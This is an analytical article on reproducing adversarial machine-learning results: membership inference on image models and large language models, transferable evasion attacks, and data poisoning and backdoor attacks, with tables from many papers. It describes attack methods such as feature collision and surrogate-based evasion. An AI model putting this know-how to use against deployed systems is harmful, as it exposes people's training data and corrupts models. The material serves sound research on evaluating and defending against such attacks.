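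Another useful check is a negative control, in which the attacker tries to separate two random groups of records that were both left out of training. The score should be close to 50%. If it is well above that, the attack may be using an accidental difference between the groups, such as how their files were processed.

Passing both tests is good evidence that the code can detect strong leakage, but it doesn't show how much a well-trained model leaks. On CIFAR-100, *A Full-Pipeline Framework* compares a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one pretrained on ImageNet.

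| | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 61.94% | 81.46% |
| Gap | 38.04 points | 18.53 points |
| Modified-entropy attack | 82.29% | 58.20% |
| Quantile attack | 81.06% | 72.56% |

The quantile attack sets a separate threshold for each record by predicting how the model would respond if the record were a non-member. It was slightly worse than modified entropy on the more overfitted model but over 14 points better on the pretrained one. Someone who tested only the more overfitted model would overestimate the pretrained model's leakage and choose the wrong attack to measure it.

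### Why matching the result can hide a mistake

If a paper reports the target model's training and test accuracy, adjusting a new model to match them is a legitimate part of a reimplementation, because the attack can still succeed or fail on that model. But if someone adjusts the model until the attack's own score matches the published one, comparing the two scores no longer tests the attack.

Suppose a bug in the new attack code lowers its accuracy from 70% to 60%. Overfitting the target model could raise the accuracy back to 70% because the two errors cancel out. The person reproducing the attack might then wrongly conclude that both the code and the model are correct. The bug would probably lower accuracy again as soon as someone used the code on another model.

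As a safeguard, a person could tune the target model to match only its published accuracy and loss, then compare the attack's balanced accuracy and its TPR at a low FPR with the published values. Many papers don't include the details needed to do this. Rezaei and Liu found only a handful that reported both the training and test accuracy of their target models.

### The dispute over overfitted targets

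Rezaei and Liu think researchers shouldn't draw general conclusions from overfitted targets, because such models "have no practical use". They point to earlier papers with gaps of more than 35, 50 and 80 points. Their own attacks on two ImageNet models that others had trained scored only 50.03% and 51.18%, even though the attacker had advantages such as full access to the model and the membership status of up to 80% of the records.

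Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos largely agree. They argue that developers often train privacy-sensitive models carefully, and that commercial training services have become better at avoiding overfitting. They also point out that the simple attack works well on badly overfitted models. A high score on such a model is therefore weak evidence that a new attack is any good.

However, they also say that real models might overfit because some real datasets are tiny and unrepresentative, and regularisation doesn't always work. The 2016 paper supports this with a model that Google's service trained on fewer than 2,000 records of places people had visited. The model had 100% training accuracy and 66% test accuracy, even though the researchers had no control over the training settings and didn't overfit it on purpose.

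The claim that overfitted models have no practical use also seems too strong. In the CIFAR-100 training run above, epoch 200 had both the largest loss ratio in the table and the highest test accuracy. Stopping at epoch 100 would have reduced the gap by 15 points but lowered test accuracy by almost 14. Rezaei and Liu recommend early stopping, but a developer who chose the epoch with the best test accuracy would have kept one of the most overfitted versions. Still, the pretrained ResNet-50 had much higher test accuracy and a smaller gap, so a developer with access to a pretrained network would have little reason to use either version.

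One of their arguments against the attacks also has a problem. They wrote that even the best attacks barely beat the simple attack, which they list at 71.97% for the CIFAR-100 model with 82.83% test accuracy. The gap formula gives only 58.6% for that model. If the formula's figure is the right comparison, their own attack beat the simple one by about eight points.

*A Full-Pipeline Framework* defines its audit mode as a worst case in which the auditor uses the true membership labels to choose the best possible attack threshold for a given model. On CIFAR-10, this raised the modified-entropy attack's accuracy from 60.55% to 66.17%. This mode strengthens the attack without requiring a leakier model, so it doesn't support the argument that targets should be overfitted because a privacy audit should look for the worst case.

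A hospital that wants to know the worst-case leakage from its own model should attack that model with the strongest methods available. If the hospital has only 250 patients and the model overfits, the audit will already reflect that overfitting. Deliberately overfitted models make more sense for testing a training service whose customers may upload very small datasets, since the developers can't know in advance how much each customer's model will memorise.

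### How to report it

A reproduction that includes a deliberately overfitted model as a control should report results for both that model and one trained as closely as possible to the paper's description. For each, readers need the training and test accuracy, the generalisation gap, the loss ratio and the attack's results. They also need to know exactly what changed between the two models, and whether the researcher chose the change before or after seeing the attack's score.

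An invented example might read: "With the paper's settings, the attack reached 55% on a model with a gap of 8 points and a loss ratio of 3. After we cut the training set from 50,000 images to 5,000, it reached 70% on a model with a gap of 35 points and a loss ratio of 60." The 55% belongs in the abstract as the result of the reproduction. The 70% is evidence that the code works and that overfitting could explain the difference. To show that it does, the researcher would need the original target model, or at least its training and test losses.

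## Membership inference on a new dataset or architecture

A membership inference attack that scores 80% on one dataset can score 56% on another even when the code has no mistakes, because the dataset and the architecture affect how much the target model memorises. *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared several types of model on several datasets and found that vulnerability depended on both.

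### What it is about a dataset that matters

A large network can usually memorise its training labels however many classes there are, but new records get harder to classify as the number of classes grows, so the generalisation gap widens. Shokri and colleagues saw this effect in 2016 when they sorted shopping records into between two and 100 classes. Their attack on Google's models had a precision of 50.5% with two classes and 93.5% with 100.

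*MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) built four datasets from Places, a collection of scene photographs. Each had 60,000 images, divided into 20, 40, 60 or 80 classes, and the target models trained on a sixth of the images. All the models reached 100% training accuracy, but their average test accuracy fell from 42.5% with 20 classes to 20.5% with 80. An attack that calls every correctly classified record a member would therefore score 78.8% with 20 classes and 89.8% with 80.

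The number of classes may not be the only reason, because the number of images per class also changed. The total number of images stayed the same, so the models had about 500 training images per class with 20 classes and 125 with 80. A third dataset with 20 classes and 125 images in each would help separate the two effects.

The gap can also change a great deal even when the number of classes stays the same. The table shows the ResNet-18 models that Liu and colleagues trained to 100% training accuracy on four datasets.

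| Dataset | Classes | Training images (approx.) | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 17,500 | 90.9% | 9.1 |
| UTKFace (faces, by race) | 4 | 5,500 | 85.2% | 14.8 |
| CelebA (faces, by expression and makeup) | 8 | 50,650 | 74.2% | 25.8 |
| STL10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 3,250 | 52.4% | 47.6 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to the complexity of the datasets. Fashion-MNIST has small greyscale pictures of clothes, while a single STL10 class, such as birds, contains colour photographs of many kinds against many backgrounds. When images within a class vary that much, a model trained on some of them generalises poorly to new ones. But STL10 also has the fewest images, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from variety.

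CelebA is better evidence that the gap doesn't depend only on dataset size. It has about nine times as many training images as UTKFace but has a larger gap. It has twice as many classes, which may contribute. Its labels may also be less consistent, and inconsistent labels, like random ones, can widen the gap. The eight classes are combinations of heavy makeup, smiling and a slightly open mouth, and people can disagree about what counts as heavy makeup.

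Leakage can also differ between classes in one dataset. On a VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10, He et al. got an attack accuracy of 84.5% for one class and 73.4% for another, which are cats and ships in the dataset's standard numbering. The gaps for those classes were 40.9 and 16.9 points. A test set with more cats would make the same attack on the same model look stronger.

### The same attacks on four sets of labels

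*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* compares CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It also includes the CIFAR-100 images with 20 broader labels, so that sharks and trout, for example, both count as fish.

In the table, the "correct label" column is calculated from the gap. The other columns give measured results for the modified-entropy attack, which sets a separate threshold for each class. The attacker chooses these thresholds using shadow models, while the auditor chooses them using the true membership labels.

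| Dataset | Gap (points) | Correct label means member | Modified entropy, attacker | Modified entropy, auditor | Auditor's TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 37.64 | 68.8% | 80.25% | 81.97% | 8.92% |
| CIFAR-100, broader labels | 25.38 | 62.7% | – | 74.67% | 0.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.91 | 55.5% | 60.55% | 66.17% | 0.41% |
| ImageNet-100 | 4.50 | 52.3% | 56.14% | 63.04% | 6.35% |

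As expected, attack accuracy falls as the gap between training and test accuracy narrows. A 20-point drop after moving this attack from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 would be no reason to look for a bug.

The ImageNet-100 row is harder to interpret because the architecture may have changed as well. The framework's table of gaps lists ResNet-18 for this dataset, but its text and attack results list WideResNet-28. That model also reached only 80.9% training accuracy, while the others reached almost 100%. Training it for longer might have widened the gap.

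The broader labels make a cleaner comparison because the images are the same. The researchers suggest that the attack became weaker because a model with fewer classes outputs fewer probabilities and so reveals less. But the correct-label attack ignores those probabilities, and its accuracy would still fall by 6.1 points, while the modified-entropy attack's fell by 7.3. The smaller gap between training and test accuracy could therefore explain most of the drop. The broader classes are also more varied than the original ones, but each has five times as many images, and the benefit of having fewer, larger classes must have outweighed the extra variety.

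The last column doesn't follow the gap. ImageNet-100 has the smallest gap, yet the auditor found 6.35% of its members at an FPR of 0.1%, about 15 times the rate for CIFAR-10. This may be partly because the auditor used the true membership labels to choose a threshold for each class. Suppose a class has 50 non-members in the test and the attack's scores contain no information about membership. The auditor can set the threshold just above the highest-scoring non-member. Each member then has a 1 in 51 chance of scoring higher, so the attack finds about 2% of members by chance, with no false positives. With 500 non-members per class, the figure is 0.2%.

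Datasets with many classes and few test records per class are the most prone to this problem. RMIA, which doesn't set thresholds by class, found only 0.68% of members on ImageNet-100 but 9.44% on CIFAR-100, so the leakage on CIFAR-100 is probably real. An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the thresholds on one half of the labelled records and measuring the attack on the other half.

The framework's results for LiRA are also a poor target for a reproduction. With thresholds from shadow models, LiRA scored 67.45% on CIFAR-100 and 52.76% on CIFAR-10, both below the correct-label attack. The researchers trained only five shadow models, far fewer than LiRA needs. They also report LiRA's audit-mode score on CIFAR-10 as 56.19% in one table and 59.19% in another.

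### Why the dataset's name isn't enough

The correct-label attack's accuracy is easy to predict on any dataset from the gap between the model's training and test accuracy. He et al. trained models with average gaps of 30.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 67.5 points on CIFAR-100. The gap formula predicts attack accuracies of 65.4% and 83.8%, and they measured 65.3% and 83.8%.

But their gap on CIFAR-100 is 30 points larger than the framework's. They trained on only 10,000 images and didn't use augmentation in their main tests. Their best attack on CIFAR-100 averaged 97.6%, about 16 points above the framework's modified-entropy attack. Two papers can both test membership inference on CIFAR-100 and get results that differ by more than many papers' results differ across datasets.

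Augmentation alone greatly reduced attack accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best attack's average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 66.9% when He and colleagues added random crops and mirror images, and to 59.9% with a stronger set of distortions. The models' test accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.1% with the crops and mirror images, and to 85.2% with the stronger set. A person who moves an attack to a new dataset and adopts its usual training recipe therefore changes both the data and the training, and the change in training may affect the result more.

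### Changing the architecture

The framework also includes six architectures on CIFAR-100. The attack results below use the auditor's thresholds.

| Architecture | Training accuracy | Gap (points) | Correct label means member | Modified entropy | RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer CNN | 64.06% | 16.24 | 58.1% | 65.22% | 63.44% |
| VGG-11 | 99.98% | 38.04 | 69.0% | 82.03% | 77.29% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.98% | 37.64 | 68.8% | 81.97% | 75.26% |
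| ResNet-34 | 99.99% | 39.11 | 69.6% | 83.93% | 76.12% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.98% | 38.04 | 69.0% | 82.29% | 72.76% |
| Swin-T | 98.85% | 13.55 | 56.8% | 67.93% | 62.43% |

VGG-11 and the three ResNets had all memorised the training set, and their modified-entropy results are within two points of each other, so the choice among them hardly matters for that attack. The results for the two exceptions can't be attributed to architecture alone. The 4-layer network never learned its training set properly, and Swin-T, a small vision transformer, started from weights trained on ImageNet because it performed badly when trained from scratch.

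The 4-layer network also has the larger gap, but Swin-T leaked more to the modified-entropy attack, by 2.7 points with the auditor's thresholds and 4.7 points with the attacker's. The loss ratio ranks the two models in the same order as the attack. It is about 1.7 for the 4-layer network and 12.6 for Swin-T, which was much more confident on its training images.

A change of architecture can affect one attack more than another. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, the modified-entropy attack's TPR at 0.1% FPR fell only from 8.92% to 7.97%, while RMIA's fell from 9.44% to 4.32%. Someone who ran only RMIA might conclude that the larger network is safer, although the modified-entropy results barely differ.

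Some attacks stopped working. An attack from the ML-Leaks paper, which trains a classifier on the model's highest output probabilities, scored 73.63% on ResNet-18 but exactly 50.00% on both the 4-layer network and ImageNet-100. An attack that gives every record the same answer also scores exactly 50% on a balanced test, so it helps to count how many records the attack flagged before concluding that the model doesn't leak.

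He and colleagues propose a predictor of attack accuracy that they say works better across datasets and architectures than the gap does. They compute the entropy of the model's output for each record, which is low when the model is confident. They then measure the Jensen-Shannon distance between the entropy distributions for members and non-members, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. This distance had a correlation of 0.996 with the accuracy of one attack. For a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, the fitted line predicted an accuracy of 76.8%, and the attack achieved 76.0%.

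The calculation requires the model's outputs on known members and non-members, which is most of what an attack needs. The line may also not hold for models trained with a modern recipe, because He and colleagues fitted it to models trained without augmentation.

### Shadow models that don't match the target

On a new dataset, an attacker may have to train shadow models on data that only resembles the target's training set. He et al. found that this made little difference. Against a CIFAR-100 model, their attack scored 96.0% with shadow data from CIFAR-100 and 95.8% with data from the 80-class Places set. They also collected about 550 photographs for each CIFAR-100 class from a Korean search engine. Against a ResNet-18, shadow models trained on those photographs gave 98.3%, compared with 98.2% for CIFAR-100. Using a different architecture for the shadow model also had little effect. Truex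 et al. also describe attack models as largely transferable.

He et al. conclude that a shadow model's data and architecture don't need to match the target's. This seems too broad, because their CIFAR-100 targets had 100% training accuracy and an average test accuracy of 32.5%. An attacker can use almost any shadow model to learn to recognise the training data of a model that overfits this much.

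The framework's results are less reassuring for weaker signals. On the 4-layer network, LiRA's accuracy fell from 63.66% to 55.58% when the researchers took its settings from shadow models instead of the true labels, even though the shadow data came from the same distribution as the target's. They recommend the quantile attack as the most stable choice, but its accuracy also fell on ImageNet-100, from 57.26% to 51.05%.

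*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) cites evidence that attacks such as LiRA wrongly flag many non-members when the reference data differ from the target's. If the target generalises well, it's safer to assume that this difference affects the results and to test for the effect by changing only the reference data.

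### What happens on public models

Most researchers train the models they attack. For *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) instead collected 910 image classifiers that others had published, covering 42 datasets. They call 665 of these "benchmark models", most of which were trained for high accuracy. The other 245 came from security research, mainly on evasion attacks. The researchers found no published target models from papers on membership inference.

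Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker some of the real training records, which is a stronger assumption than using shadow models requires, and used each dataset's test set as non-members. On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the modified-entropy attack had an average AUC of about 0.565. A small neural network trained to recognise members was usually no better than guessing. Earlier papers had reported much stronger results on these datasets. Zhang and colleagues think the difference arises because the public models they attacked were more accurate and less overfitted.

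The attacks were also weak on models trained on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes. Their AUC was generally below 0.6, even though these models overfitted more than those trained on the simpler datasets. On CUB-200-2011, which has photographs of 200 bird species, the modified-entropy attack had an AUC above 0.8 on almost every model, so more classes don't always mean more leakage.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's large and diverse training set makes members harder to detect, but they didn't test this. ImageNet-1k has well over 1,000 training images per class, compared with about 30 in the bird dataset. Training the same network on 30 ImageNet images per class, and again on several hundred, would show how much of the difference in detection comes from size.

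Their ImageNet result also depends on the attacks they chose. They tested only simple ones and measured only AUC, which can hide confident identification of a few records. The review by Jebreel and colleagues lists a LiRA result on ImageNet-1k with a TPR of 0.85% at an FPR of 0.001%, or 850 times the rate for guessing. This shows that a large dataset is not enough to protect every record, though the public models may leak less, because the researchers trained that target themselves and its gap was 35 points.

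The number of classes can also affect how an attack should be built. The neural-network attack did badly on ImageNet-1k when its input was all 1,000 output probabilities. Using only the three largest raised its AUC by 5.1% on average, to about the level of the modified-entropy attack. Earlier work had found no difference between the two inputs on smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10. A faithful reimplementation of the original attack could therefore fail on ImageNet-1k because of its choice of input.

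Poor training of the target model is usually a reason to suspect that an attack's result is exaggerated, but it can also make the attack look weaker, so a researcher could underestimate the risk. The less accurate security models in the collection seemed less vulnerable than benchmark models with a similar gap between training and test accuracy.

### The Purchase and Texas tables

Purchase-100 and Texas-100 are the usual datasets for testing attacks on tabular data instead of images. Shokri and colleagues introduced both in a 2016 paper. Purchase-100 contains shopping data, and Texas-100 contains hospital stays labelled with the patient's main procedure.

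Shokri and colleagues created the classes in Purchase-100 with a clustering algorithm that grouped similar shoppers. Predicting these groups isn't a real task that any business depends on, so there is little outside evidence of how accurate a good model should be.

The review by Jebreel and colleagues gives 90% as the best known test accuracy for Purchase-100 and lists three attack papers whose target models reached 75.5%, 80.9% and 83.4%. The baseline model in the 2026 LiRA study reached 94.91%. The gaps between training and test accuracy for these four models range from 4.79 to 24.5 points, so the correct-label attack would score from 52.4% to 62.3% on nominally the same benchmark.

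The review's best known accuracy for Texas-100 is 57%, which comes from the 2016 attack paper itself. A target model can therefore count as competitive by matching an old target model. The target models in two later papers had similar test accuracies, 53.0% and 52.3%, but their training accuracies were 100% and 81%, so the correct-label attack would score 73.5% on the first model and 64.4% on the second.

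Jebreel and colleagues also object that neither table covers a whole population, so an attacker who knows a few facts about a patient can't be sure that a matching record belongs to that patient. This is a fair point about privacy harm, but it applies to every dataset in their review and doesn't make an attack result harder to reproduce. The tables are still useful for comparing attacks on the same saved model, but much less useful for comparing a new percentage with one from an older paper.

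### When the non-members are newer than the members

In most of the image experiments above, the members and non-members came from a random split of one dataset. Researchers who attack a large language model usually can't do this, because the developer has already chosen the training text and may not have published it. Many therefore guess, treating text from before the model's training as members and newer text as non-members.

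WikiMIA, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses older Wikipedia articles as members and articles about recent events as non-members. An attack can therefore succeed by recognising the date. Suppose that 95% of the newer articles mention a year after 2022, and only 2% of the older ones do. A rule that calls an article a member if it mentions no such year would have a TPR of 98%, an FPR of 5% and a balanced accuracy of 96.5%, without querying the model.

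In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested rules that ignore the model on eight published evaluation datasets. The rules used clues such as dates and characteristic words, and they outperformed the best published attacks. Those attacks may still have detected some membership, but we can't tell from their scores.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere (and How to Fix It)*. They trained a classifier that uses only which words a text contains and tested it on six datasets from the literature. Members and non-members differed strongly in every dataset assembled after the model's release. More than ten new attacks had appeared in the preceding months, and many of their evaluations used such datasets.

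Splitting members and non-members at random removes differences, such as date, that can make an attack appear to work. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a public text collection with its own held-out portion. The attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. The researchers say this is partly because the models were trained on a huge amount of text only about once, which gave them little chance to memorise any one passage. Members and non-members also overlap, since a "new" article may quote sentences that appear many times in the training data. When the researchers chose non-members from a later period, the attacks seemed to work again.

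Those attacks used fairly little compute, which left open whether stronger ones would succeed. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested LiRA on models with 10 million to one billion parameters, using shadow models trained on more than 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). LiRA beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Many decisions about individual texts also depended so much on the random choices made in training that they were statistically no better than a coin flip.

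In their review, Jebreel and colleagues describe attacks on large-scale models as barely better than guessing. That is accurate for attacks that need little compute but slightly too pessimistic about LiRA. The largest model in the 2025 experiments is small by current standards, and training dozens of shadow copies of a leading commercial model would be impractical for almost anyone. The results are therefore better evidence about which evaluations to distrust than about how much the largest models leak.

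A mismatch between the members and non-members used to test the attack can produce a high score even when the attack detects nothing about the model. Poorly matched shadow data usually weaken an attack instead, so a success is still informative.

### Checks for a new dataset

The safest way to start is to draw members and non-members at random from the pooled records before training. If one person contributed several records, such as repeated hospital scans, all of them should go on the same side. Otherwise, a "non-member" scan may look like a member because the model was trained on another scan of the same patient. The list of members and non-members should be saved with the model. According to Jebreel and colleagues, a later team that ran LiRA's offline version with the original code got clearly lower accuracy than the published figure, and different data splits are one possible reason.

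If the model already exists and its training data can't be split again, the researcher needs a baseline that doesn't use the model. For text, this can be a classifier based on word counts, plus a simple rule based on dates. For images, it can be a small network trained to separate members from non-members using only the images and their file size and format. The researcher should train the baseline on some of the records and test it on others, where it should score close to 50%. If it scores 70% and the attack scores 72%, the attack's result shows very little. Subtracting 20 points from the attack's score wouldn't correct it, because the attack and the baseline may rely on the same clues for some records and not for others, so it is better to find new non-members.

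The last check is to report the training accuracy, the test accuracy and the gap between them, along with the number of classes and the number of training records in each class. Jebreel and colleagues examined 61 combinations of attack and dataset and couldn't calculate the gap for 24 of them. The gap was more than ten percentage points in 27 of the other 37.

These figures let a reader judge a transfer before seeing the attack's score. Suppose an attack scored 80% on a model with a gap of 38 points and now scores 60% on a new dataset where the gap is 11. That result is unsurprising, because the CIFAR results above show a drop of about that size. If the score falls to 60% while the gap stays at 38 points, the correct-label attack would score nine points higher, and the attack code is the first thing to check.

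## Evasion, poisoning and reconstruction attacks on new data and models

One poisoning attack succeeded in 92% of trials on the small network used in the original paper, but in only 4% on ResNet-18, a more common network. Evasion and reconstruction attacks can weaken just as much when the data or model changes. The generalisation gap is less useful for predicting these drops than it is for membership inference. It's more useful to ask what the original experiment gave the attacker, such as a copy of the target model or the labels of the private images. Papers don't always list these advantages, and some are visible only in the code.

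### Evasion attacks that move between architectures

An attacker who can't see inside the target model can attack a different model, the surrogate, and send the resulting images to the target. This works if the two models make similar mistakes.

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that changes a model's answer when added to almost any image. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described a method that builds one by going through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't change the model's answer for an image, the method finds a small extra change that does, adds it to the pattern, and brings the pattern back within the perturbation budget. They reported that patterns made on one network often fooled others.

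Kühne and Tödtli (2020), in *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to reproduce those results on the same five architectures. They made each pattern from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested it on 50,000 other images. Each cell in the table gives the original fooling rate, then the reproduced one. The fooling rate is the percentage of images whose predicted label changed.

| Pattern tested on | Made on VGG-16 | Made on VGG-19 | Made on VGG-F | Made on ResNet-152 | Made on Inception |
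|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78 → 59 | 74 → 51 | 42 → 32 | 47 → 31 | 39 → 16 |
| VGG-19 | 73 → 52 | 78 → 54 | 42 → 32 | 46 → 33 | 40 → 16 |
| VGG-F | 63 → 46 | 64 → 45 | 94 → 90 | 46 → 42 | 46 → 42 |
| ResNet-152 | 63 → 38 | 58 → 33 | 47 → 24 | 84 → 73 | 46 → 16 |
| Inception | 57 → 60 | 54 → 58 | 48 → 56 | 51 → 55 | 79 → 82 |

In the reproduction, the average fooling rate was 72% when the same network served as surrogate and target, compared with 83% in the original paper. When the pattern was transferred to another network, the rate was 39%, compared with 52%. The reproduction therefore confirms that patterns transfer between networks, but with a fooling rate about a quarter lower than originally reported.

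The original paper left out several details, including which trained weights it used, so Kühne and Tödtli downloaded public ones. They ran 20 passes over the images, whereas the original had stopped at a chosen error rate. They also couldn't consider all 1,000 ImageNet classes when searching for each small change, and considering more classes usually raised the fooling rate.

All five patterns did better than in the original paper against Inception and worse against every other network. Kühne and Tödtli suggest that their settings may have suited Inception. But patterns made on Inception transferred much worse than in the original, so the advantage seems to come from using Inception as the target, not as the surrogate. Their public copy of Inception may be easier to fool, or their code may scale its inputs differently. Testing one saved pattern on both copies would show whether the copy matters.

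Their written algorithm might also explain some of the losses on the other networks. It rescales the whole pattern to fit the budget, while the usual method for an ℓ∞ budget trims only the pixel changes that exceed it. With a limit of 10, changes of 20 and 5 become 10 and 2.5 after rescaling, but 10 and 5 after trimming. If the code follows this algorithm, its patterns are weaker than they need to be.

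Using more than one surrogate may help. Kühne and Tödtli built a pattern by alternating between Inception and VGG-16. It fooled ResNet-152 on 41% of images, compared with 38% for a pattern built with VGG-16 alone. They didn't measure how much results vary between runs, so the three-point gain could be chance.

### Evasion attacks on robust models

All five of those networks had ordinary training. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue that researchers still test most black-box attacks on such models, often with large perturbation budgets. They ran 13 attacks on two versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which means it was trained on attacked images. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4/255. LGV, an attack that uses a surrogate, fooled the ordinary version on 90% of images, but none of the attacks reached 17% on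 the adversarially trained version.

They then attacked robust models with other architectures. The table shows attack success rates in percent. LGV uses only a surrogate, TREMBA uses surrogates and queries to the target, Square Attack uses only queries, and AutoAttack has full access to the target.

| Robust target model | LGV | TREMBA | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.27 | 4.06 | 20.58 | 50.53 |
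| ResNet-50 | 2.92 | 3.56 | 16.05 | 43.84 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 2.58 | 3.22 | 15.09 | 42.87 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.92 | 1.34 | 8.90 | 28.01 |
| Swin-B | 0.91 | 1.14 | 8.71 | 27.14 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1.07 | 1.47 | 8.56 | 25.95 |
| Swin-L | 1.03 | 1.25 | 8.65 | 25.98 |

One team trained the first three models, and another trained the last four using much more data augmentation and pretraining. Within each group, architecture makes little difference to LGV. For example, the results for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer, are almost the same. The training recipe therefore probably explains more of the difference between the two groups than architecture does, although the groups differ in both.

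The surrogates in these tests were trained in the ordinary way, so they no longer resembled the targets. Djilani and colleagues also tried robust surrogates. The table shows success rates for GHOST, which attacks many random variations of one surrogate, and BASES, which combines several surrogates and adjusts the weight given to each by querying the target.

| Attack | Surrogates | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
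|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | Ordinary | 49.36% | 0.53% |
| GHOST | Robust | 17.95% | 8.16% |
| BASES | Ordinary | 81.08% | 1.26% |
| BASES | Robust | 17.94% | 12.55% |

Using a robust surrogate made GHOST 15 times as successful against Swin-L but reduced its success against the ordinary model by almost two-thirds. Someone who reproduced the attack on a robust target with the original surrogate would conclude that it hardly works, whereas with a robust surrogate it is weak but not negligible.

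The BASES comparison is harder to interpret because its robust surrogates included Swin-B, a smaller model from the same family as the target, trained by the same team with the same defence. Some of the improvement may come from that similarity. GHOST's surrogate came from a different team.

Djilani and colleagues also compared the models' gradients on 1,000 images. Robust models' gradients resembled those of other robust models more than those of ordinary models, which would explain why a matching surrogate helps. They note that BlackboxBench, a comparison of 59 attacks that Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, found the same benefit from matching training methods.

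A ranking based on AutoAttack may not hold for transferred attacks. One defence that mixes a robust network with an ordinary one came second in the AutoAttack ranking. But against several attacks transferred from ordinary surrogate models, it did worse than older models with plain adversarial training, probably because the surrogates resembled its ordinary network.

One of the study's headline results is a poor target for a reproduction because it may combine a change of model with a change of budget. According to a summary, Square Attack's success rate falls from 79.04% on the ordinary model to 16.06% on the robust one. In the main text, however, 79% is the success rate at a budget of 16/255, while 16.06% matches the result at 4/255.

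### What poisoning experiments supplied

In targeted poisoning, an attacker alters some training images so that the finished model misclassifies one chosen image. Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a plane, t, to come out as a frog. In an attack known as feature collision, the attacker starts with a real frog photograph, b, and searches for an image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

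Here f gives an image's features, the numbers a network computes before its final layer classifies the image. The first term brings x's features close to the plane's, and the second keeps x looking like the frog to a person. A model trained to classify x as a frog may then classify the plane as a frog too. But the attacker computes f on one particular network, and a target model with different features may classify the two images differently.

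Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested this attack and three others. One is the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the chosen image's features with those of several poisoned images, and the other two are backdoor attacks. The team rebuilt each attack's original setting as closely as they could, then changed one thing at a time. Each number below is a success rate in percent over 100 trials, and a dash means the change was already part of the original setting.

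| Change | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Normalisation, augmentation and SGD | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as target model | 4 | – | 80 | 18 |
| Budget of 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Pretraining on separate data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Architecture unknown to attacker | 4 | 16 | – | 2 |

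The attacks depended on different parts of the experimental setup. Switching to ResNet-18 barely affected the clean-label backdoor, but data augmentation almost eliminated it. The convex polytope attack did slightly better when the model had been pretrained on separate data. The original experiments for three of the attacks used the same CIFAR-10 images for pretraining and for the later training with poison, which isn't how people normally reuse a pretrained model.

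The original target models were also badly overfitted. The network used for feature collision had 99.99% training accuracy but only 73.96% test accuracy. Training it with augmentation and SGD raised its test accuracy to 85.91% and also made it harder to poison.

Schwarzschild and colleagues say that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison than those trained with Adam, but their results support this for only one of the two attacks they compared. With augmentation, the convex polytope attack succeeded 37% of the time with Adam and 12% with SGD. Feature collision succeeded more often with SGD (51%) than with Adam (42%), although the difference may be due to chance. Most of the fall in feature collision's success rate from 92% must come from the augmentation and normalisation.

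Some of the published figures conflict. For the convex polytope attack with augmentation and SGD, the main text gives 19.09%, while the appendix gives the 12% used above. The appendix also lists the hidden-trigger backdoor's original budget as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another, so the backdoor's ten-point loss in the budget row may not be a real effect.

### One per cent of a dataset isn't a fixed budget

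Papers often describe the strength of a poisoning attack as the percentage of the training data it poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept this percentage at 1% and varied the size of the dataset.

| Poisoned images / all training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 / 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
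| 200 / 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

The convex polytope attack is the best of the four on the smallest dataset and the worst on the largest. Two papers could therefore use the same 1% poisoning budget on datasets of different sizes and reach opposite conclusions about which attack is stronger. A reproduction needs to match both the number of poisoned images and the size of the dataset.

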